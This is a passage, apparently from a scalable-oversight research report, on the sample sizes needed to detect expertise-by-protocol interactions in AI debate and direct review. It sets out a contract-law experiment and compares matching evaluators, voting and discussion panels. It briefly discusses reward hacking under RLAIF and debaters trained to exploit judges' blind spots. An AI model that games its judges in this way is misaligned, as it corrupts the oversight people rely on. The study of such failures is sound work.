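Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a protocol advantage of the same size, because the interaction's standard error is twice as large. If the interaction is half the size of the advantage, it takes 16 times as many. Gelman derives both factors in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). He also calculates that a study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large, and that the interactions that do reach significance are overestimated more than threefold on average.

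The factor of 16 holds only if the interaction is half the size of the average effect. Gelman calls this a reasonable default assumption, and his follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), shows how the factor changes with the size of the interaction. Suppose debate's average advantage is 10 points. If novices gain 12.5 points and experts gain 7.5, estimating the interaction takes 16 times as many people as estimating the average advantage. If they gain 15 and 5, it takes four times as many, and if they gain 20 and 0, it takes the same number.

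Other statistical sources agree that the required sample depends heavily on the size of the interaction. The statistics blog Data Colada finds that if a trait removes 70% of an effect, an experiment that uses 100 people to detect the effect needs 800 to detect the interaction. In a table for medical trials in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the total sample quadruples each time the interaction halves, from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types by shape, because an interaction is usually easier to detect when the effect reverses between groups than when it only weakens.

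Showing a crossover takes more people than showing an ordinary interaction, because a significant interaction doesn't prove that there is a crossover. Suppose debate beats direct review by five points for novices and loses by five for experts. About 3,000 people would be enough to show that debate's advantage differs between the groups, but the result might still be compatible with debate being slightly better for both. To rule that out, the researchers need a significant difference between the protocols in each group, in opposite directions. For an 80% chance of getting both, each group needs about 89% power, which by the same formulas takes about 7,900 people in total. If the effects are +10 and −10 points, about 2,000 are enough.

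### What the existing experiments could detect

Carro and colleagues did plan their experiment around an interaction. They calculated that they needed 20 people in each of ten cells (five protocols and two belief groups) to have 80% power for a "medium" effect of f = 0.25. The quantity f is the standard deviation of the effects across cells, divided by σ. In a two-by-two comparison, if the protocol advantage differs between groups by D, the interaction moves each cell up or down by D/4. So

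f = D/(4σ), or D = 4 × 0.25 × √0.24 ≈ 0.49

A medium effect (f = 0.25) is a difference of 49 points. For example, debate would have to help one group by 40 points and harm the other by nine. The calculation covers all five protocols together, but f = 0.25 still requires a difference of at least 50 points between some pair of them. The convention for f comes from studies of continuous measurements and is a poor guide for answers that are either right or wrong.

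With a standard error of about 15 points for the interaction in final accuracy, the experiment had 80% power to detect a difference of 42 points. If the true difference were 10 points, the experiment would have had about a 10% chance of detecting it, and any statistically significant estimate would have been at least 30 points, three times the true difference.

With 896 sessions, Rahman and colleagues had somewhat more power. If every session had come from a different person, the study would have had 80% power to detect an interaction of about 18 points. The interaction they found in final accuracy was about 10 points.

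Recchia and colleagues used simulation to estimate power for their main experiment on direct review. With 106 people judging 48 questions each, they would have 90% power to detect a gain of four questions, or about 8 percentage points, from the AI-written guidelines. That was a sensible size for their main question. To detect with the same power a gain four percentage points larger for lawyers than for non-lawyers, they would have needed 16 times as many people, about 1,700, half of them lawyers, but they had ten people with legal experience.

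Unequal groups require more people. If a share q of the people are experts, the experiment needs 1/(4q(1 − q)) times as many people as it would with equal groups. With one expert in ten, a 10-point interaction requires about 8,400 people instead of 3,000. Researchers who want to compare experts with novices should therefore recruit the two groups separately instead of relying on enough experts to sign up.

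### Several judgements from each person

Most of the noise in these calculations comes from scoring each person on a single question. Suppose instead that everyone judges K questions under each of two protocols. A person's accuracy under one protocol then has a sampling variance of σ²/K, and the difference between her two accuracies has twice that. People's true advantages also vary, with a standard deviation we can call τ. The measured advantage of one person, picked at random from a group, has variance

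V = τ² + 2σ²/K

and with n people in each of two groups, the interaction has a standard error of √(2V/n). If τ is 10 points and K is 12, V = 0.01 + 0.48/12 = 0.05. A 10-point interaction then needs

n = 2 × 0.05 × 2.8²/0.10² ≈ 78

people per group, or 156 in all instead of 3,000. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of K.

| Questions per protocol (K) | People per group | Judgements in the whole experiment |
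|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 3,070 |
| 4 | 204 | 3,260 |
| 12 | 78 | 3,740 |
| 24 | 47 | 4,510 |
| 48 | 31 | 5,950 |

Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but it doesn't save judging time. The total number of judgements rises because extra questions for the same person can't reduce the variation between people. Even with unlimited questions per person, the experiment would still need about 16 people in each group.

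Needing fewer judges is valuable when suitable people are rare. Rahman and colleagues found their 68 judges among 650 people. At that rate, finding 3,000 judges would take a survey of almost 29,000 people, while finding 156 would take about 1,500.

Nobody has measured τ well for any pair of oversight protocols, so 10 points is a guess. When K is 12, the required group size isn't very sensitive to τ. The experiment would need 67 people per group if τ were 5 points, and 125 if it were 20.

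#### The sample of questions

The formula for V leaves out the variation between questions. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, explain that conventional power calculations also leave it out, so they fail when a sample of people responds to a sample of items. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, a later review, warns that ignoring this variation can also seriously bias the test.

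If σ_Q is again the standard deviation of the interaction from question to question, and Q the number of questions, then

SE² = 2V/n + σ_Q²/Q

For 80% power to detect a 10-point interaction, SE² can be at most (0.10/2.8)², or about 0.0013. If σ_Q is 20 points and all judges see the same 24 questions, the second term alone is 0.0017. Power would then never exceed about 69%, however many judges took part.

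| Questions in the experiment (Q) | People per group, with σ_Q = 20 points |
|---|---|
| 24 | Impossible |
| 48 | 226 |
| 96 | 116 |
| 200 | 93 |

Each person can still judge as few as 12 questions per protocol, as long as different people get different questions. Writing another 50 questions is probably cheaper than recruiting another 110 experts in each group, so researchers should spend money on questions first.

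The questions should also come from many topics. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions about only ten technologies, and a person's mistaken belief about supersonic aircraft could affect all ten questions on that topic. If the interaction varies mainly between topics, their effective Q is closer to ten than to 100.

#### Practice and carry-over

People may improve with practice or get tired as they judge more questions, and what they learn under one protocol may carry over to the next. After reading 12 debates, a judge who reviews an answer directly may start asking herself what an opponent would say. This would make direct review look better than it normally is and debate's advantage look smaller. If experts pick up the habit faster than novices, it could also create an interaction between protocol and expertise that wouldn't exist among people who had used only one protocol.

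Researchers can vary the order of the protocols to balance the effects of practice and tiredness, but this doesn't remove carry-over when one protocol teaches evaluators more than another. They can check for carry-over by analyzing only the first protocol each person used, though this leaves out part of the data.

The safest design is to give each person one protocol throughout, and it may require fewer extra people than one would expect. Recchia and colleagues' estimates suggest that judges' accuracy has a standard deviation of only about seven points. If so, an experiment in which everyone judges 24 questions needs about 190 people if each uses one protocol, compared with 156 if each uses both. Most of the reduction in sample size evidently comes from asking each person many questions, and only a little from having each person use both protocols. But if the standard deviation were 15 points,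 the single-protocol experiment would need about 400 people. Having each person use both protocols is therefore most useful when judges differ widely in ability.

### One experiment in full

The experiment below tests whether debate's advantage over direct review depends on how much an evaluator knows about the subject. It uses contract law, where researchers can recruit real experts and where Recchia and colleagues showed that two-option questions can be hard for non-experts.

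#### People

The researchers recruit 130 lawyers and 130 professionals from other fields with a similar level of education. The calculation above requires 116 in each group, and the other 14 allow for dropouts. Before anyone sees a protocol, all candidates take two tests. One measures knowledge of contract law, and the other uses short disputes about invented stories, where legal training doesn't help, to measure skill at judging arguments.

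The researchers then fill four cells of 65 people, with stronger and weaker judges among both lawyers and non-lawyers, to separate the effect of judging skill from that of legal knowledge.

Deliberately recruiting people with high and low scores also increases power, because it widens the range of the trait. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from a Cambridge research unit, notes that selecting people in a way that narrows this range reduces the power to detect the trait's interactions. But the experiment would teach us less about people in the middle, such as law students.

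#### Questions and the AI's accuracy

The experiment uses 96 questions, each with two possible answers, covering as many kinds of contract and dispute as it can. Lawyers who take no further part check the answers. A small trial with other people identifies questions that almost everyone gets right or wrong, and these are removed, since no protocol can much raise the score of a lawyer who would get 95% alone.

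The researchers choose the 96 questions so that the AI system's own answer is right on 72 of them, or 75%, and they tell every participant this figure. Whenever participants have AI help, they also see the AI system's original answer, so someone who always defers to it scores 75% under any of the AI protocols.

Revealing the AI's answer may make debate less effective. Recchia and colleagues say that a debate judge would ideally not know which side the AI favours, but they think real evaluators will often see or guess the answer first. If the researchers revealed the answer only in direct review, any difference between the protocols could simply reflect that only the evaluators in direct review were able to defer to the AI.

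#### Protocols

Each person judges 12 questions in each of four conditions: a three-round debate between two copies of the AI system, a second-order recursive critique, a direct review of the AI's answer with a short explanation, and the no-help baseline.

In all four conditions, people have up to 12 minutes per question and may search the web, but not with AI tools. If direct review had a shorter limit, debate could look better just because people had longer to think. The researchers also record how long people take. Each person works for at most 9.6 hours, spread over a few weeks. This is a lot of work, but Recchia and colleagues' freelancers took on a similar amount, and few dropped out.

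The AI system writes all the debates, critiques and answers beforehand, so lawyers and non-lawyers read the same texts. This also means judges can't question the debaters, so the results may not apply to interactive debates.

After each question, judges choose an answer and estimate the probability that it is right. The main measure is the accuracy of their choices. The researchers also use the probabilities to calculate the agent score difference, which measures how much a protocol rewards an AI system for arguing for the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend calculating it from squared errors, because their logarithmic version becomes infinite when a judge gives an answer a probability of zero. Judges don't see the correct answers until the end, because feedback would speed up their learning during the experiment.

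#### Order

The protocols come in one of four orders.

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debate | Direct review | No help | Recursive critique |
| 2 | Direct review | Recursive critique | Debate | No help |
| 3 | Recursive critique | No help | Direct review | Debate |
| 4 | No help | Debate | Recursive critique | Direct review |

Each protocol appears once in every position and follows each of the other three once. The researchers divide the 96 questions into eight sets of 12, each with nine right AI answers and three wrong ones. Everyone gets four sets, which rotate so that each question appears equally often under each protocol. The researchers also pair every lawyer with a non-lawyer who gets the same questions under the same protocols and in the same order, so a set of easy questions can't favour debate for only one group.

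#### The registered test and the model

Before collecting data, the researchers publish one main hypothesis, that debate's advantage over direct review is larger for non-lawyers than for lawyers. Non-lawyers have more to learn from a debate, but they may also be less able to follow it, so the test is two-sided. All other comparisons, including those with recursive critique, are secondary.

For person i judging question j under protocol p, the model is

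logit P(correct) = a_p + b_p·E_i + c_p·S_i + d·t + u_ip + v_jp + w_jp·E_i

The logit is the log-odds of a right answer. The terms are:

- a_p is the general level of accuracy under protocol p.
- E_i is the person's score on the test of legal knowledge, and b_p is how much that knowledge matters under protocol p.
- S_i is her score on the judging test, and c_p is how much judging skill matters.
- t is the question's place in her sequence of 48, so d measures practice or tiredness.
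- u_ip is how much better or worse she is under protocol p than people with the same scores.
- v_jp is how much easier or harder the question is under that protocol.
- w_jp is how much more or less legal knowledge matters for that question.

The registered interaction is b_debate − b_review, and the hypothesis is that it is negative. The variation in u between debate and direct review corresponds to τ, and the variation in w corresponds to σ_Q. Rahman and colleagues' model included neither source of variation.

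The researchers scale the knowledge score so that the average lawyer is at +½ and the average non-lawyer at −½. In his follow-up post, Gelman recommends coding two groups this way because a_p then describes accuracy averaged over both groups. Coding them 0 and 1 would make a_p describe only the group coded 0, and readers often mistake such a figure for an average.

The researchers also have to say in advance which scale they will report the interaction on. Here they use the fitted model to predict the accuracy of an average lawyer and an average non-lawyer under each protocol, and report the interaction in percentage points with its 95% confidence interval.

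The sample-size formulas only approximate this model. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should simulate data with a known 10-point interaction, fit the model, repeat this a few thousand times, and count how often the result is significant. They can then check how that count changes if τ or σ_Q is larger than they expected, or if a fifth of the lawyers drop out.

### What each result would mean

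With 130 people in each group and the variation assumed above, the 95% interval for the interaction would extend about seven points on either side of the estimate. The table gives invented results.

| Debate's advantage over direct review, lawyers | Non-lawyers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −8 points | +8 points | A crossover. Lawyers should review directly and non-lawyers should judge debates. |
| +3 points | +15 points | Non-lawyers should have debate. For lawyers, the gain may be too small to justify the time, or may not exist. |
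| +15 points | +3 points | Knowledge helps people use a debate. Debate could be a good way for experts to supervise AI systems, but it isn't a substitute for expertise. |
| +12 points | +11 points | Debate is better for both groups. Any difference between them is probably smaller than about eight points. |
| +4 points | +9 points | Unclear. The difference could be anywhere from −2 to +12 points. |

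Scores can also be compared with the no-help baseline and with the 75% that evaluators would get by always deferring to the AI. Suppose non-lawyers score 55% alone, 74% with direct review and 75% with debate. The AI has helped them a great deal, but neither protocol has made them more accurate than copying its answers would. If they score 80% with debate, they must be catching some of the AI's errors.

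The researchers should also report accuracy separately for the 24 questions the AI got wrong, although on those questions the experiment would have 80% power only for interactions of nearly 20 points. A developer who mainly wants to know which evaluators catch errors should choose questions that the AI gets wrong half the time, even though people may then trust the AI less.

If debate's advantage depends on judges' scores on the judging test and not on their legal knowledge, an organisation should choose debate judges by testing them, whatever their profession. If it depends on neither, the two traits may not matter much, or the tests may measure them poorly. The recursive critique results would give the first direct comparison with debate for the same human judges, but any difference between groups in those results would be a secondary finding and would need its own registered test.

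Whatever the first experiment finds, the researchers should repeat it with 260 new people and 96 new questions. The repeat needs only debate and direct review, which halves the work for each participant. Its size should be based on the smallest difference that matters, here 10 points, and not on the difference estimated in the first experiment. That estimate will be too large if it was significant partly by luck.

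Even if the 10-point interaction is real, two experiments with 80% power will both find it only 64% of the time, so one significant and one non-significant result would not be much of a contradiction. The researchers should plan from the start to combine the two experiments, which would narrow the interval to about five points either side. They also have to commit to the second experiment before they see the first result, because the combined estimate will be too large if they repeat only significant results.

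## Is it better to match evaluators to protocols, use one protocol for all, or combine evaluators in panels?

If an experiment like this one found a crossover, an organisation would still have to decide whether matching its evaluators to protocols was worth the effort. It could instead give everyone the protocol that works best on average, or have several people judge each question and combine their verdicts.

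### What matching is worth

In the invented table B, debate is better by eight points for group 1 and direct review is better by four points for group 2. Suppose 60% of an organisation's evaluators belong to group 1.

| Policy (invented) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct review for everyone | 64.4% |
| Debate for everyone | 67.6% |
| The better protocol for each group | 69.2% |
| The same, with a quarter of each group sorted wrongly | 67.6% |

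Perfect matching beats debate for everyone by only 1.6 points, because 40% of the evaluators change protocol and each gains four points. If the organisation sorts a quarter of each group wrongly, the gain disappears. With a share m sorted wrongly,

gain from matching = 1.6 − 6.4m points

Someone from group 1 who is wrongly assigned to direct review loses eight points, twice what someone from group 2 gains there. When a quarter of each group is sorted wrongly, only two thirds of the people labelled "group 2" belong to it. Moving one of them to direct review gains four points two times in three and loses eight points one time in three, so the average gain is zero. The organisation should therefore move people away from debate only when it is more than two-thirds sure that they belong to group 2.

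An error rate of a quarter isn't especially pessimistic. In the experiment on beliefs about technology, people's general belief differed from their first specific answer about a third of the time. If a third of the labels here were wrong, matching evaluators to protocols would give 67.1%, slightly worse than using debate for everyone.

Matching helps more when neither protocol is clearly better on average. If only a third of the evaluators were in group 1, using debate for everyone would give 66%, and so would using direct review for everyone. Perfect matching would give 68.7%, and any sorting better than chance would help. Matching can also save time if direct review is quicker than debate, though the organisation has to weigh that against the effort of testing people.

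### Why a person's own record is a weak guide

An organisation could skip the groups and try each person under both protocols. But a person's measured advantage is partly luck. If τ is again the standard deviation of people's true advantages, and each person judges K questions per protocol, the reliability of the measurement is

τ² / (τ² + 2σ²/K)

This is the share of the variation in measured advantages that reflects real differences between people. With τ at 10 points, σ² at 0.24 and 12 questions per protocol, this share is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.20, so four fifths of the variation is noise.

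Suppose debate is better than direct review by 3.2 points on average, as in table B with 60% in group 1. One evaluator gets seven of 12 questions right with debate and nine of 12 with direct review, so direct review looks better for her by almost 17 points. With a reliability of 0.20, our best estimate for her should move only a fifth of the way from the average towards her own result. We would then estimate that direct review is better for her by less than one point.

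The next table shows how much an organisation could gain, compared with using debate for everyone, if it estimated each person's advantage in this way and chose their protocol accordingly. The gains are calculated on the assumption that true advantages follow a normal distribution.

| Questions per protocol | Reliability | Gain from matching (our calculations) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.6 points |
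| 48 | 0.50 | 1.5 points |
| 192 | 0.80 | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 2.6 points |

Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes about 190 questions under each protocol, all with answers the organisation already knows. At eleven minutes per question, about the length of a session in the COVID-19 study, that is about 70 hours of work per person across both protocols. Reliability would be higher if people varied more than assumed here, but the value of τ is still a guess.

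Sorting evaluators by a trait avoids most of this work. For example, one large experiment could establish that non-lawyers do better with debate on legal questions, and each new evaluator would then need only a short test of legal knowledge. But it is hard to find a trait that affects results enough to sort by.

### The search for learning styles

Educators have looked for such traits for decades. According to the theory of learning styles, people learn best when teaching suits their style, for example when "visual learners" are given diagrams. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) sets out the evidence needed to justify this. Researchers must sort students by style, randomly assign each group's students to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same test. The results must then show a crossover interaction.

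The literature on learning styles included several thousand articles, but Pashler and his co-authors found only one study that might meet this standard. It reported that students did better on two of three kinds of assessment when a summer course matched their strongest ability. But it used only about a third of the students tested, excluded outliers without giving reasons, and reported only heavily processed scores. A better-designed study by Massa and Mayer tried nearly 20 ways of separating visual from verbal learners and found no benefit from matching help screens to either type.

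People had fairly stable preferences about how to study, but in Massa and Mayer's work these were almost unrelated to their measured abilities. Asking evaluators whether they would rather judge debates or review answers directly may be an equally poor way to find out which makes them more accurate.

*The Generalist's Corner*, a later article on learning styles, reports that most questionnaires used to identify a person's style are unreliable. Even if matching worked in principle, teachers who relied on these questionnaires would assign many students to the wrong method, as in the last row of the first table.

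Research on ability has been somewhat more successful. In one study of fractions lessons, weaker students did better on the harder problems after highly structured teaching, and stronger students did better after less structured teaching. Other studies found no such interaction, and one found something closer to the reverse. Pashler and colleagues think studying specific mental skills may be more productive than studying general ability. In one experiment they describe, questions inserted into a textbook chapter helped readers who struggle to build a coherent picture of a text. The questions didn't help good readers, and made them worse at remembering material the questions didn't cover.

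For oversight, this suggests matching protocols to specific tasks an evaluator can't do, such as following a proof or noticing an evasive reply, rather than to a broad label like "expert". It also suggests that finding a useful match could take a long time. But Pashler and colleagues warn against concluding that every version of learning styles has failed, since many have never been properly tested. Many ways of matching people to oversight protocols have not been properly tested either.

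A less ambitious approach is to keep one protocol and vary how much help the evaluator gets. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers weakened an AI judge, expecting it to rely more on the debate because it couldn't solve the problems alone. Letting the first debater answer its critic helped this judge more than the standard one. With that extra turn, the weak judge was nearly as accurate as a standard judge that saw only the answer and the critique. Its verdicts still became less reliable during training, at about the same rate as the standard judge's.

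If people behave similarly, weaker evaluators should get longer debates. Sorting mistakes would also do less harm than in table B. A strong judge given an extra round by mistake would mostly lose time, unless the extra round misled her.

### Taking a vote

A vote needs no information about who suits what. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right (p³) or exactly two are (3p²(1 − p)). Together these come to

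3p² − 2p³

Three evaluators who each score 67.6%, the score when everyone uses debate, would therefore score 75.3% by majority vote. That gain of almost eight points compares with 1.6 for perfect matching, but it takes up to three times as much work. The organisation can save some of that work by asking two evaluators first and bringing in a third only if they disagree, which takes 2.4 evaluators per question on average and gives the same verdicts. If each evaluator is right less than half the time, majority voting lowers accuracy, so three evaluators who are each right 40% of the time score 35% together.

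Carro and colleagues report human results for voting and for two kinds of discussion.

| Procedure | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

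The weighted vote counted each judge's vote in proportion to her stated confidence, so one very confident judge could outvote two unsure ones. Both kinds of voting became significantly more accurate after the debate (p = 0.028 each, after correction) and reached the highest accuracy of any procedure in the study.

However, the researchers simulated the votes by sorting people into 72 groups of three afterwards. Each group's members had read the same debate, either in the main debate condition or before one of the discussions. The voting results therefore reuse answers that appear elsewhere in the table. Grouping people differently would have given somewhat different figures, so averaging over many possible groupings would be more reliable.

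The p-values are also evidence only that groups did better after the debate than before it, not that they did better than individuals. We calculate that individuals in the three conditions were right 58.6% of the time after reading the debate, so majority voting added about four percentage points and weighted voting about seven. With 72 groups, the standard error of each voting score is nearly six points. Weighted voting gave the right answer in two more of the 72 groups than majority voting did, both before and after the debate.

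Voting also makes the debate's effect look larger. The people in these groups gained 13 points from the debate as individuals, while the groups gained 19.4. Near 50% accuracy, the formula for independent votes turns each point of individual improvement into about 1.5 points for the group, so a 13-point gain becomes about 19.5. We would therefore expect the extra improvement from voting alone, even if the debate helped group members no more than it helped anyone else.

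A group's accuracy depends heavily on who is in it. After the debate, groups in which most members held the true general belief were right 83.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for groups in which most held the false one. This 42-point gap is larger than the corresponding 26-point gap between single judges in the main debate condition. Voting can therefore reduce accuracy when most of an organisation's evaluators share a misconception.

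### When everyone makes the same mistake

The formula overstates the benefit of voting if judges tend to be wrong on the same questions. Suppose false arguments fool every judge on 30% of the questions, and on the rest each judge is right 96.6% of the time. Individual accuracy is still 67.6%, but a vote of three now gives only 69.8%, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 70%.

The forum post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the same distinction more formally. It treats the human judge as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. A protocol can average out random noise by consulting the human often enough, but if most of the probability is on the wrong answer, asking again only reinforces the mistake.

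A panel of language models can be barely more accurate than the best single model. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on judging whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time. Three judges that were each right 88% of the time and made independent mistakes would have reached 96%. *SLMJury* attributes the small gain to the best judges sharing most of their mistakes. Choosing models with different weaknesses might help, but an organisation would need to know in advance which questions each model gets wrong.

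The human results look closer to independent voting. If the group members were right 45.5% of the time before the debate and 58.5% after it, the formula gives 43.3% and 62.6%, almost exactly the reported scores. Their true starting accuracy isn't published, so this is only a consistency check. These judges knew little about the subjects and were probably guessing often, which makes their mistakes more independent. Specialists who trained at the same school might make more of the same mistakes.

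### Talking it over

Discussion could help if people with good reasons persuade the others. Carro and colleagues put two to four people in a chat room after the debate, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part and closed the session after three to ten minutes. Of 127 people, six changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and seven changed from the right answer to a wrong one.

In the mixed condition, each person talked to two AI systems, one arguing for each answer, without being told what the systems were. This was effectively another short debate. Nine of 105 people changed to the right answer and six changed to the wrong one, so the rise in accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1% could easily be chance.

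Yet average confidence rose by about five points in both kinds of discussion. If people become more confident without becoming more accurate, their confidence is a poorer guide to whose vote should count. An organisation that weights votes by confidence should therefore ask people how confident they are before the discussion.

These results don't rule out a benefit from discussion on other tasks. Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues, in which one-minute discussions in small groups worked better than averaging independent judgements. The questions Carro and colleagues used depended on facts that most participants didn't know, so often no one in the group had anything to add. A doctor and a lawyer discussing a malpractice case would have more knowledge to share.

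The AI panels show more clearly how voting can fail. The researchers gave some judges a true belief and the others a false one, so that one side always outnumbered the other by one. Half the panels had a wrong majority by design, so it isn't surprising that voting scored only 54% with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and 56% with seven.

When judges discussed the question, those in the minority were more likely to change their answer. In panels of three copies, 25% of minority judges did so, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges changed. Requiring agreement lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%, mostly because of panels whose majority began with the true belief and then abandoned it.

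Judges in the minority might give in only when they are wrong, but this depended on who else was on the panel.

| Minority judges who changed their answer | Those who were right | Those who were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of copies of one model, judges with the right answer gave in more often than judges with the wrong one. In the varied panels, which drew on five models with different personas, judges with the wrong answer gave in more often, though this reversal is statistically significant only for panels of seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven varied judges from 58% to 64% and slightly lowered that of seven copies.

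This is evidence that variety can make discussion productive, but it doesn't show which kind matters, because the panels differed in both models and personas. The researchers also didn't test voting in varied panels. Since models with induced beliefs are poor stand-ins for people, the results are weak evidence of how much human jurors need to differ.

### Juries against an adaptive debater

The case for panels is stronger when debaters can learn to exploit a judge's blind spots. If the three judges on a panel have different blind spots, a debater has to exploit two blind spots in the same debate, which gives an honest opponent more to expose. A panel is no safer than one judge if all three judges have the same blind spot.

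Voudouris, Witte and Akata make a theoretical case for juries along these lines in their paper on judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, their paper leaves open how well jurors' confidence tracks their accuracy, how diverse jurors need to be, whether they should deliberate, and whether juries should mix people with AI systems. The experiments above offer first evidence on all four questions, but not on how well a jury would resist debaters trained to win two votes.

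Jurors could also share fewer mistakes if they saw different material. In the human voting groups, all three people had read the same debate, so any persuasive false argument reached all of them. An organisation could show each juror a separately generated debate, or have one juror judge a debate while another reviews the answer directly with sources. The experiment on contract law would allow a first test of mixed protocols without collecting extra verdicts, because it gathers many verdicts on every question under each protocol. Researchers could group those verdicts into panels and compare three debate judges with a panel drawn from debate, direct review and recursive critique.
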